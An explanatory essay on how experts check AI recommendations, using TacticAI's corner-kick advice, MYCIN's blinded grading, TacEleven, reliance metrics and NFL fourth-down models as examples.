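# How experts check AI recommendations in sport, medicine and other high-stakes professions

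## What it means for an expert to check a model's recommendation

Computer programs now advise professionals in many high-stakes fields. Football coaches get suggestions for corner kicks, radiologists get a second reading of a scan, and judges deciding on bail get a score for the risk a defendant poses. Most of these programs are learned models, meaning that developers fitted their behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Some only predict what will happen. Others recommend a particular action, usually to an expert who can follow the recommendation or override it. This arrangement relies on the expert to catch the model's mistakes, and researchers in computer science, psychology, medicine and sports analytics have studied whether experts do.

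*TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for corner kicks that Google DeepMind developed with experts from Liverpool FC. A coach whose team has conceded a shot from a corner can enter the positions of all 22 players, and the model returns a new arrangement of the defenders with a lower estimated chance of a shot. Before using that arrangement, the coach might want to know whether the model predicts corners accurately, whether the arrangement would prevent shots, and whether coaches make better decisions with the model than without it. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

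Predictions are the easiest to check because they can be compared with the outcomes in match records. Wang and colleagues trained their model on four-fifths of 7,176 Premier League corners and tested it on the rest. In about 78% of the test corners, the player who touched the ball first was among the three the model rated most likely to do so.

The system used its own shot predictor to estimate the value of its recommendations. For 100 corners that had led to a shot, it rearranged the defenders, and the average estimated chance of a shot fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Nobody had played the rearranged corners, and the calculation held the attackers in place, though real attackers react.

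### The outcome nobody sees

That gap is general, because only the action somebody takes has an outcome to observe. Anyone comparing it with the rejected action must estimate what the rejected action would have led to. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer learns how well candidates perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome.

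The problem distorts models as well as tests of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this using X for the recorded facts about a case, Y for the outcome, and D for the human decision that determines whether anyone observes the outcome. The employer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a candidate with this record would do well. A model fitted to past employees estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that such a candidate does well given that a recruiter chose to hire them. The two can differ a good deal if recruiters noticed something in the interview that was not recorded.

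More records of the same kind do not solve this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to compare the algorithm with the human exactly under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with identical records, whether the outcome was observed is unrelated to what the outcome would be. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A judge who reacts to something in the courtroom that is missing from the records can break the first assumption, and then the data may support only a range of answers. A coach can also break it by keeping the old setup whenever a key defender has an injury that the tracking data do not show. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how well a different way of deciding would have done, has to deal with this problem.

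Recommendations are easier to check against outcomes in some professions than in others. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so anyone can compare it with the weather that follows. A radiologist's report doesn't affect whether a patient has a tumour either, but a patient whom nobody suspects of having one may never get the test that would confirm it. Recommendations for corner kicks are among the hardest to check. Nobody sees how the rejected setup would have worked, and a single corner is weak evidence even about the setup the team used, because whether a team concedes depends only partly on how well it defends.

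### Following and overriding

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions whose right answer is known into four groups, by whether the advice was right and whether the expert followed it. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the machine. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is one possible cause of over-reliance.

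The table applies the four cells to an invented yes-or-no task. Two experts each see 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them.

| Model's advice | Expert's response | Final decision | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Right | 72 | 78 |
| Right | Overrides | Wrong (under-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Follows | Wrong (over-reliance) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Right | 8 | 14 |

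Both experts follow 84 recommendations, but A makes 80 right decisions (72 plus 8) and B makes 92 (78 plus 14). A hospital or club that recorded only the acceptance rate would miss this difference.

Experts who follow 84 recommendations and override 16 could differ even more. The best possible expert would override only wrong advice and make 96 right decisions, while the worst would override only right advice and make 64. Schoeffer and colleagues derive this range for any model that beats chance and any acceptance rate. Someone who picked the 16 at random would average about 70 right decisions, so Expert A, with 80, can tell good advice from bad to some extent. But A corrected eight wrong recommendations and overrode eight right ones, so the total was the same as if nobody had checked the model.

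B corrected 14 of the model's mistakes and overrode two of its correct recommendations, and so beat the model. Complementarity usually means that expert and model together do better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues ask only that the final decisions beat the model's, which B's do. Schemmer and colleagues require the pair to beat the unaided expert too, and the table doesn't show how often B would have been right without advice. The stricter definition seems better, since an expert who gets 95 cases right alone has no use for a model that brings the figure down to 92. Frequent overriding rules out complementarity under either definition. An expert who follows fewer than 60 of this model's recommendations cannot beat it, because at most 20 of the more than 40 overrides can correct a mistake, and the rest replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

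Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" in a second sense, based on totals, to mean following a model more often than it is right. In that sense A and B over-rely equally, since each followed the model 84 times and it was right 80 times, although A accepted twice as much wrong advice.

Real participants can do worse than Expert A. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 members of the public judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in all. One group saw only the model's overall verdict and made 61.8% of decisions correctly. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, and reached 66.9%. Both groups did worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting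 all the advice. The second group accepted more right advice than the first, but it also accepted wrong advice in more trials (16.1%, against 14.1%), so the extra information made participants more likely to follow the advice without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

Counting decisions in this way treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. A missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so a radiologist who accepts extra false alarms to avoid a miss may be acting sensibly while scoring badly. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate several reasons for an apparently poor decision to follow a model. The person may have misjudged how likely the model was to be right, or may have judged that correctly and then applied the wrong rule. The researcher may also have weighed the possible mistakes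 differently from the person.

Advice is not always simply right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A corner setup that places seven defenders well and three badly is just as hard to classify as right or wrong.

### What the expert thought first

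Expert A followed 12 wrong recommendations but might have made the same 12 mistakes alone, in which case the model didn't cause them. To find out, researchers use the judge-advisor design. The judge, meaning the person who makes the decision, gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

With the first answer on record, Schemmer and colleagues set aside every case in which participant and model agreed from the start, because an observer cannot tell there who relied on whom. They describe the remaining cases with two rates:

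- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither rate means much alone.

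In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers had selected the reviews so that half of the model's advice was wrong. When participants who got the advice without explanations disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 29.59% of the time if it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.87% of the time if it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, which suggests they could hardly tell the two apart, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it.

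Where the answer is a number, such as a player's transfer value or tomorrow's temperature, the same design yields a finer measure:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it outright. In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone estimates the flight from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, receives the advice 500 and settles on 450, which gives a weight of 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 data sets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found an average weight of 0.39. The only factor that independently predicted the weight was what experimenters told people about the adviser's quality. In *Strategic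 Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants gave two AI advisers and a human expert similar weights, between 0.38 and 0.44.

The measure has limits, the most serious being that it contains no information about whether the advice was any good. A weight of 0.9 is admirable with an accurate adviser and alarming with a poor one. Averages can mislead too. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it whole the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, though this person never once compromised. (In their own experiment, with 89 people estimating proportions of coloured dots, compromise was in fact the commonest habit.)

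Researchers must handle some cases by convention. The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first answer, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* dropped 16 trials for that reason. When people move away from the advice, researchers usually record a zero, which, as Bailey and colleagues note, biases the average towards finding that people take advice. The formula also doesn't suit a choice between distinct options, such as whether to replace a pitcher, because a baseball manager can't move partway towards the advice.

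Asking people for an answer before they see the model's also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in much real work nobody commits to a decision before seeing the model's output, and that people who have committed may stick to their first answer. A coach who opens the software and finds a setup already on the screen has not given an answer first, as a volunteer in a judge-advisor experiment has. The volunteers are also seldom experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers. The same measures can be used with professionals, though the results may differ.

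### Four views of a sound check

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what should count as a sound check. Some would ask qualified experts to judge the recommendation, since they can assess a plan that nobody has yet tried. Others trust only results, because they also doubt expert opinion. A third group would test the expert and the model together, because that is how the advice will be used and because, as Expert A shows, a capable person using a capable model may do no better than either would alone. Still others would leave the decision to the professional, who is responsible for the case and may know things about it that are not in any data set.

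## The case for expert approval as the test

A coach has to decide whether to use a new corner setup before it has any results, so people who favour expert approval as the test would ask those who know the game.

One reason to use expert approval as the test is that waiting for results takes a very long time. A Premier League team defends about five corners a match, or roughly 190 a season, and in the records that Wang and colleagues used, about 24% of corners led to a shot. Suppose a new setup cut that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need to defend about 1,700 corners with the old setup and another 1,700 with the new one, which would take almost 18 seasons. A handful of experts can judge fifty setups in far less time.

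Experts also know which plans their players can carry out. TacticAI's data on each player covers only his position, movement, height and weight. When Wang and colleagues showed its suggestions to staff at Liverpool, the staff thought that certain runs would work only for defenders with high physical ability or fitness, and a coach knows which defenders those are. An expert can also point to the part of a plan that is wrong, which helps a developer more than learning only that the team conceded a goal.

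Another argument is that a recommendation can't bring any benefit unless the experts who would use it approve of it. A coach who thinks a setup is foolish won't train players in it, so it will never prevent a shot, however good it is. Wang and colleagues similarly write that the ultimate test of their assistant is "its practical downstream utility being recognised by professionals in the industry".

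This argument assumes that experts can tell a good setup from a bad one by looking at it, which only evidence about outcomes could confirm. It also assumes that they would give the same verdict no matter who drew the setup. Medical researchers found problems with this second assumption in the 1970s.

### Grading antibiotic advice blind

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its developers wrote its rules by hand, but its advice was as hard to check against outcomes as a learned model's, so they asked specialists to grade it. The team explains in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that an early study, on patients with bacteria in the blood, gave encouraging results that were hard to interpret. The study was not blinded, so the graders' opinions of computers could have affected their marks, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment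 for each patient. Approval in the earlier work was about 75%, and the team began to wonder whether experts with such different styles would ever approve of anyone's advice more often.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, designed a study to deal with both problems. They collected the drug choices of MYCIN and nine human prescribers for ten cases of meningitis. Eight independent specialists then graded all of the choices without knowing which were MYCIN's, a method called blinding. This produced 800 judgements.

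The specialist graders found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of their judgements. The five faculty specialists among the human prescribers scored slightly lower, between 42.5% and 62.5%. Without the human scores, nobody could have known whether graders rejected 35% of MYCIN's choices because the advice was bad or because they were hard to please. The study covered only ten cases of one disease, but its blinding and its comparison with human prescribers are useful for judging later research in football.

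### How TacticAI arrives at a setup

TacticAI takes a single frame of tracking data, recorded at the moment of the corner kick, and turns it into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each of the 22 players is a node, which stores the player's position, velocity, height and weight, and whether they are taking the corner. An edge joins every pair of players and records whether they are teammates. The graph doesn't include players' names or any information about the flight of the ball.

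A neural network then updates each node several times using information from the other players, and it learns from past corners how much weight to give each player. Each node ends up with a short list of numbers describing that player's situation relative to everyone else's. A corner from the left and its reflection on the right should get the same prediction, so the network processes each corner together with its mirror images. It therefore doesn't have to learn the symmetry from a few thousand examples.

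The model first uses these numbers to give each player a probability of being the receiver, the player who touches the ball first. The full model's top three included the real receiver 78% of the time. A version that treated every player in isolation reached 71%, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on the relations between players.

Predicting shots was harder. Wang and colleagues got poor results when they asked the network directly whether a corner would lead to a shot, so they split the question by receiver:

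P(shot | corner) = Σᵢ P(shot | receiver = i, corner) × P(receiver = i | corner)

For each player, the model multiplies the chance that he gets the ball by the chance of a shot if he does, then adds up the results. A striker with a 30% chance of getting the ball, and a 50% chance of a shot if he gets it, contributes 0.15 to the total. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted shots that happened with the share of actual shots that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1, and predicting a shot at every corner would score about 0.39. Splitting the question raised the model's score from 0.52 to 0.68, and the mirror images brought it to 0.71.

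A separate network generates the recommendations. It trains on real corners, each labelled by whether a shot followed, and learns to reproduce the players' positions and velocities. To get advice, a coach takes a corner that led to a shot and changes the label to "no shot". The network then generates new positions and velocities for the defenders and leaves the attackers where they were. In effect, it moves the defenders closer to where defenders tend to stand at corners without shots.

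That is a sensible way to find ideas, but it can't show whether a position prevents shots or is just common among good teams. Strong defensive sides may favour certain positions and also concede few shots for other reasons, such as having players who are better at heading the ball. Because the graph doesn't include players' names, the network may reproduce positions that don't themselves prevent shots.

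The same weakness affects the estimate of how much the recommendations help. TacticAI's own shot predictor gave the adjusted defences a slightly lower chance of conceding a shot. When the researchers instead adjusted the attacking team at corners that had produced no shot, the predicted chance of a shot rose from 0.18 to 0.31. The predictor and the generator are different networks, but both learned from the same corners. If a strong team's harmless habit looks protective in the records, the generator will reproduce it and the predictor will score the result as safer. Lower scores from the predictor are therefore weak evidence that fewer shots would follow, and the case for the recommendations depends mostly on the human ratings.

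### What the Liverpool raters did

Three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant from Liverpool's staff took part. Wang and colleagues told them nothing about the tasks in advance and hid the names of teams and players. None of the corners tested were in the model's training data.

The raters first tried to tell which of 50 corners were real and which TacticAI had changed. Their F1 scores averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.65. These scores are hard to interpret, because a rater who gave the same answer every time could score 0.67 if that answer was right for half of the corners, but all five raters found the task difficult. Most looked for something odd, such as an opponent left in open space. One asked only whether the situation could have happened, and called most of the corners real. Specialists in corners tried to remember the exact setup from a match. The result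 suggests that TacticAI seldom produces absurd setups, though a realistic setup can still be a bad one.

For the same 50 corners, the raters named the attackers most likely to touch the ball first. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever at least one of a rater's names was among the model's top three, and the average success rate was 0.79 (0.81 for real corners and 0.77 for altered ones). The raters could name as many players as they liked, and some named three to five at nearly every corner while others rarely named more than one. With ten attackers to choose from, a rater who names five at random will match at least one of the model's three choices 92% of the time, and a rater who names one at random will do so 30% of the time. So 0.79 could mean close agreement or very little, depending on how many names each rater gave.

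The third task was about finding similar corners, which analysts do when they study an opponent's routines. Each rater saw 50 pairs of corners and said whether the two in each pair were usefully similar. TacticAI had chosen some of the pairs using its internal description of the players, and a simpler method had chosen the others by comparing raw positions and movements. On average, the raters approved of 59% of TacticAI's pairs and 36% of the simpler method's. Wang and colleagues' announcement for DeepMind gives 63% and 33%, the figures from an earlier draft. This is the most convincing of the four results, because the raters judged a competing method by the same standard.

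In the last task, which tested TacticAI's recommendations, each rater compared 50 real corners with versions in which TacticAI had moved the defenders. They scored each change as an improvement (+1), no real difference (0) or harmful (−1). The mean score was 0.7, and most raters favoured TacticAI's version in 45 of the 50 cases. The raters liked changes that helped defenders follow an attacker's run or put the goalkeeper in a better position, and in one case they thought TacticAI had moved ten defending players usefully.

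### What the raters compared

In the announcement, Wang and colleagues call this a blind study in which raters did not know which tactics came from real play. The paper's supplement describes a more complicated procedure. The researchers showed raters the two versions side by side, told them the one on the left was the reference, and asked them to judge the adjustments on the right. To control for bias, the researchers swapped the versions in some randomly chosen pairs, so that TacticAI's suggestion became the reference.

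The swap was a good precaution. A rater who assumes that any change is an improvement will prefer the right-hand version in every pair, and in swapped pairs that counts against TacticAI. The raters' difficulty in spotting altered corners also suggests that they couldn't easily recognise the model's work. But the researchers say only that they swapped "a subset" of the pairs. If that subset was small, a rater who always preferred the right-hand version would still have given TacticAI a high mark. Separate results for the swapped pairs would show whether this happened. A simpler design would label the two versions A and B, put each on the left half the time, and not mention a reference or an adjustment.

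Another problem is that TacticAI's revisions were compared only with the original setups, which show where players stood at the moment of the kick, not necessarily where their coach had told them to stand. The raters thought the tool would be most useful for finding players who had neglected their instructions. Correcting such lapses is worthwhile, but a competent analyst with the same picture might do it too. Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers who had the same ten cases. The equivalent in football would be to have analysts redraw each corner by hand and mix their versions with TacticAI's. Without that comparison, the 90% figure is evidence that the raters preferred the revised defence to the original, but not that a model was needed to revise it.

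Wang and colleagues defend keeping the attackers fixed by arguing that the attacking team usually sets up first and the defenders respond. That argument is fair but incomplete, because a rater looking at a still picture has to imagine how the attackers would react to the new defence, and some raters may not have tried.

Another concern is that the raters worked for Liverpool, which supplied the data and helped to develop the system. Two of the paper's authors, William Spearman and Ian Graham, also worked for the club during the research. Nothing suggests that the raters were dishonest, but people tend to favour a project that their colleagues have spent years on, and staff at one club are likely to share ideas about how to defend a corner. Coaches elsewhere might have liked the same setups less. Only one of the five raters was on the coaching staff, so the study provides little evidence about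 whether the people who choose and train corner routines would accept the advice.

### Why equal averages do not prove agreement

Wang and colleagues report that the five raters agreed closely about the recommendations. They base this on an analysis of variance, which found that the raters' average scores did not differ by more than chance would explain. But raters with the same average score can still disagree about most of the cases.

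Suppose two coaches each judge ten setups, and each calls seven better and three worse. On the scale from −1 to 1, both have an average of 0.4, and an analysis of variance would find no difference at all. Now suppose that the three setups the first coach dislikes are all ones the second coach likes, and the reverse:

| | Second coach: better | Second coach: worse |
|---|---|---|
| **First coach: better** | 4 | 3 |
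| **First coach: worse** | 3 | 0 |

They agree on only four of the ten setups, so a club that asked them which to adopt would get contradictory advice about the other six.

Cohen's kappa is a measure designed for this problem. It compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the observed agreement is 0.4. Two coaches who each said "better" at random 70% of the time would both say it in 49% of cases and both say "worse" in 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.4 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about −0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If the two coaches had disliked the same three setups, their averages would have been the same, but kappa would have been 1.

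One weakness of kappa is that it can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every verdict is favourable. Suppose two coaches each approve nine out of ten setups but reject different ones. They agree on eight, yet kappa is slightly below zero because two people who approve that often would agree 82% of the time by chance. Researchers would do well to report raw agreement too when raters like a system as much as they liked TacticAI.

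The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how closely the Liverpool raters agreed case by case. Wang and colleagues calculated a t value, which is larger the more consistently the scores lie above zero. It was between 5.84 and 7.88 for the individual raters, and 9.20 for the average of the five raters' scores on each corner. If the raters' opinions had been unrelated, averaging would have cancelled out much more of the variation and given a value of about 15. The lower figure implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between raters, assuming that their average scores were similar. So the raters agreed to some extent about which recommendations were better, but one rater's scores would have been a poor substitute for another's.

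The experts disagreed more clearly about the likely receivers, and the same kind of test divided them into three groups. Wang and colleagues think people in different jobs look at different features of a corner kick. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to want more than one person from each job.

### TacEleven and a stricter group of raters

*TacEleven* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for attacks in open play, developed with the French club AJ Auxerre. A coach supplies the last few moments of an attack and an instruction in ordinary language. A generator trained on more than a million passes, carries and other events then draws several ways play could continue, and a language model that can also interpret images picks the one that best fits the instruction. For a longer move, the system repeats the process from the end of each step.

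Zhao and colleagues recruited 36 participants: 24 players, nine practitioners such as coaches, and three experts from Auxerre. In the first questionnaire, participants saw a real and a generated version of the next step in each of 50 scenes, in random order, and picked the real one or said they couldn't tell. They were right 43.49% of the time. Because they could also say they couldn't tell, it is more useful to compare right answers with wrong ones, which were almost equal in number in every group. This part of the study was properly blind, and it supports the claim that single generated steps look realistic.

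When participants came to judge quality, Zhao and colleagues labelled each version as real or generated. The answers depended on who was judging:

| What participants judged | Raters | Generated version better | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, 50 scenes | All participants | 44% | 27% | 28% |
| Single steps, 50 scenes | Three Auxerre experts | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Longer moves, 30 scenes | Three Auxerre experts | 41% | 31% | 28% |

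The experts thought the single steps were worse more often than better. Zhao and colleagues still find the 34% encouraging, because the system can produce many tactics quickly and cheaply. That is a reasonable defence of a tool for generating ideas if a coach has time to discard the bad ones, but not of a tool whose first suggestion a coach might follow.

The experts' verdict became mildly favourable for longer moves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people find such moves harder to think up, so the system has more to offer. The system's moves may also have benefited from the comparison, because real attacks often lose the ball within a step or two, as the researchers note elsewhere in the paper, and almost any completed move looks good beside a lost ball. Three experts judging 30 moves gave only 90 verdicts, of which about 37 were "better" and 28 "worse", so one expert with a different taste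 could have reversed the balance.

In the last questionnaire, participants considered ten failed attacks from a match between Paris Saint-Germain and Monaco. The system offered five alternatives to each attack, and participants said how many a team could adopt. The average across all participants, not just the three experts, was 2.63 out of five, which Zhao and colleagues report as an adoption rate of 52.50%. Nobody proposed human alternatives for comparison, and "adoptable" is an easier standard to meet than "better".

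On the scale that Wang and colleagues used, the Auxerre experts' answers average about −0.07 for single steps and 0.10 for longer moves, against 0.7 for TacticAI. But TacticAI's raters judged small changes to a defence, while the Auxerre experts judged new attacks that they knew a computer had produced, so the scores don't show that TacticAI is the better system. We can't tell from the study's design whether knowing this made the experts harsher, or more generous because one of the authors works for their club.

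Other details make the results less reliable. Participants were expected to judge 50 single steps in eight minutes, less than ten seconds for each. The appendix lists the participants as five people from Auxerre, 20 football enthusiasts and 20 youth players, which differs from the main text, so it is unclear whose opinions the percentages represent.

### What a good rating study needs

The raters should come from outside the project and should do the job that the advice is for. The job mattered in TacEleven's results, where the 36 participants overall preferred the generated steps but the three with the most relevant experience did not. Outside raters are not hard to find. In *Can Semantic Methods Enhance Team Sports Tactics?*, Di Rubbo, Neri and colleagues (2026) asked two people with coaching experience, neither involved in the match or in building the system, to judge a half-time recommendation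 for a German youth team. The two did not know the final score, so they couldn't approve of the advice merely because the team had won.

Di Rubbo and colleagues also compared their system with a rule that recommends build-up play, a patient style based on short passes, in every situation. The system had recommended build-up play too, so both got the same ratings. One coach called the advice appropriate and the other called it partially appropriate. Because sensible advice is often easy to produce, researchers who want to find out whether a model adds anything need to compare it with a simple rule and a competent person, and the raters must not know which is which. Afterwards, the researchers can ask the raters to guess the source of each option to check whether the blinding worked.

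A single half-time decision could not separate the system from the simple rule. Such a comparison needs many cases in which the two give different advice. The number of cases matters even when the result looks decisive. A majority of raters judged TacticAI's suggestions favourably on 45 of 50 corners, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 78% and 97%. With nine out of ten, the rate would still be 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 56%. These ranges allow for luck in the choice of corners but not in the choice of raters. All five raters were from Liverpool, and more corners would not show how coaches at other clubs would vote. A study needs raters from several clubs to show that. They all need to judge the same cases, and the study needs to publish their verdicts case by case so that readers can calculate the agreement themselves.

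## The case for results as the test

Raters from several clubs could show whether coaches in general like a corner setup, but not whether it prevents shots. People who favour results as the test doubt that experts' opinions are much of a guide to that. They would score the model and the experts against what happened and trust whichever did better.

The evidence for using results as the test goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected about twenty studies that compared professionals with simple formulas at predicting the same outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner would offend again. In one study, college counsellors who had interviewed students and read their files predicted first-year grades no better than a formula that used only school grades and one test score. The formula also matched or beat the professionals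 in nearly all the other studies.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of this kind, most of them from psychology and medicine, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on. In many of the studies the two were about equally accurate, so the evidence that experts seldom beat a formula is stronger than the evidence that they are bad at their jobs.

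One reason to judge recommendations by their results is that experts are inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 psychologists who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. Unlike a person, a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, which is enough to explain the small gain.

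Experts also disagree with each other, as MYCIN's graders and the Liverpool raters did. If their judgements are this unreliable, an expert's objection is weak evidence that a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an expert 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 38% of cases. The model will be right in 24% of all cases and the expert in 14%, so the model will be right in 63% of the disagreements. The objection is a reason to trust the model less, but not to override it. If a second, equally good expert independently objects as well, the model's chance of being right falls to 42%. In practice a second objection lowers it by less, because experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

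Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts may see such exceptions where there are none.

Most of these studies compared predictions with outcomes that researchers could look up. Among sports, American football has done the most to estimate what would have happened if the coach had chosen differently.

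### When to go for it on fourth down

A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If the first three fall short, the team can try a field goal, worth three points, or punt, which means kicking the ball away to push the opponents back. It can also "go for it" and use the last attempt to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ended.

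In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer made the best-known early case for going for it more often on fourth down. He estimated how many points having the ball was worth at each place on the field. Coaches went for it too rarely to provide much data, so he used third downs to estimate how fourth-down attempts would turn out. His analysis favoured going for it in many situations where coaches nearly always kicked.

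Points are not quite the right goal, though. A team that is four points behind with ten seconds left gains nothing from a field goal. Newer models therefore estimate win probability, the team's chance of winning from the present state of the game. If p is the chance of gaining the yards and W is the win probability after each result, the coach should go for it when

p × W(success) + (1 − p) × W(failure) > W(kick)

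Suppose the team's chance of winning is 0.62 if it tries for the yards and gains them, 0.42 if it tries and fails, and 0.50 if it kicks. The break-even chance of gaining the yards is (0.50 − 0.42) ÷ (0.62 − 0.42), or 0.40, so the team should go for it if its chance is better than 40%.

A coach may have a good sense of p but will find it hard to know from experience whether failing leaves the team with a 42% or a 38% chance of winning. At 38%, the break-even point rises to 0.50, so the recommendation depends on small differences between numbers that only a model can supply.

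In *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, Ruscio and Guiliano (2021) used game results to test advice on fourth downs in American football. They examined about 73,000 fourth downs from 2001 to 2019. They first tested Romer's rule and a later one, both of which use only the ball's position and the yards needed. Teams that followed either rule won only slightly more often. Ruscio and Guiliano then trained a model that also used the score, the time left, the betting odds and the weather. Following its advice was much more strongly associated with winning.

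This evidence favours the richer model, but less than it seems to. Well-run teams may make better fourth-down decisions and also win for other reasons. The test was also flawed, because the researchers held out a tenth of the plays each time by selecting individual plays rather than whole games. The model could therefore be trained on one fourth down and tested on another from the same game, with the same winner.

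Yam and Lopez's 2019 study, which Ruscio and Guiliano describe, makes a fairer comparison. It matched plays with a similar score, time and field position in which one coach went for it and the other kicked. Estimated win probability rose by an average of one percentage point after teams went for it and fell by one after they kicked. The results of going for it also varied more, which helps explain why coaches see it as the risky choice.

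### How much of the advice is settled

In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) object that the win probabilities behind published fourth-down advice are estimates. Different data would have produced different estimates, so a gain of only a point or two in win probability is open to doubt.

The researchers' own model learned from 229,635 first-down plays, but these came from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share the same result. The researchers judge from simulations that the data are worth about half as many independent plays, which have to cover every combination of score, time, field position and other factors.

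To measure the uncertainty, Brill and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap. They drew games at random from the records, allowing the same game to come up more than once, and then drew at random from the spells of possession within each game. They then refitted the whole model to this slightly different set of records. They did this 101 times and counted how many of the refitted models produced the same recommendation.

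In one of their examples, from a 2023 game, the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points in the third quarter. They needed three yards and were 17 yards from the end zone. The model estimated a 48% chance of gaining the yards. The Patriots' win probability would be 49.9% if they succeeded and 32.5% if they failed, or 40.8% overall if they went for it. Attempting a field goal would give them a 39.7% chance of winning, so the model recommended going for it, with an estimated gain of 1.1 percentage points.

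Ben Baldwin, an analyst whose automated account posts advice during games, had put the gain from passing up the field goal at 3.6 points and called the recommendation strong. But the field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models, and the 90% interval for the gain ran from a loss of four points to a gain of five.

Brill and colleagues then looked at all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022. They were confident of the advice on 48% of them, where at least 83% of the refitted models agreed. On 27%, fewer than two-thirds of the models agreed. A small estimated gain was not always uncertain, as they were confident of about a fifth of the recommendations with an estimated gain below one point. Even on the plays where they were confident, they found that coaches kicked too often.

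They conclude that on an uncertain play, analysts should not recommend anything or criticise a coach who ignores the model. They seem right about the criticism, but withholding a recommendation goes too far. A coach can't abstain on fourth down, and an option that looks slightly better is still the better bet if there is nothing else to go on. The uncertainty does mean that a coach should need less evidence to overrule the model. On the Patriots' play, the break-even chance of success was about 41%. A coach who had good reason to put his team's chance at 40% instead of 48%, perhaps because a blocker was limping, should have kicked.

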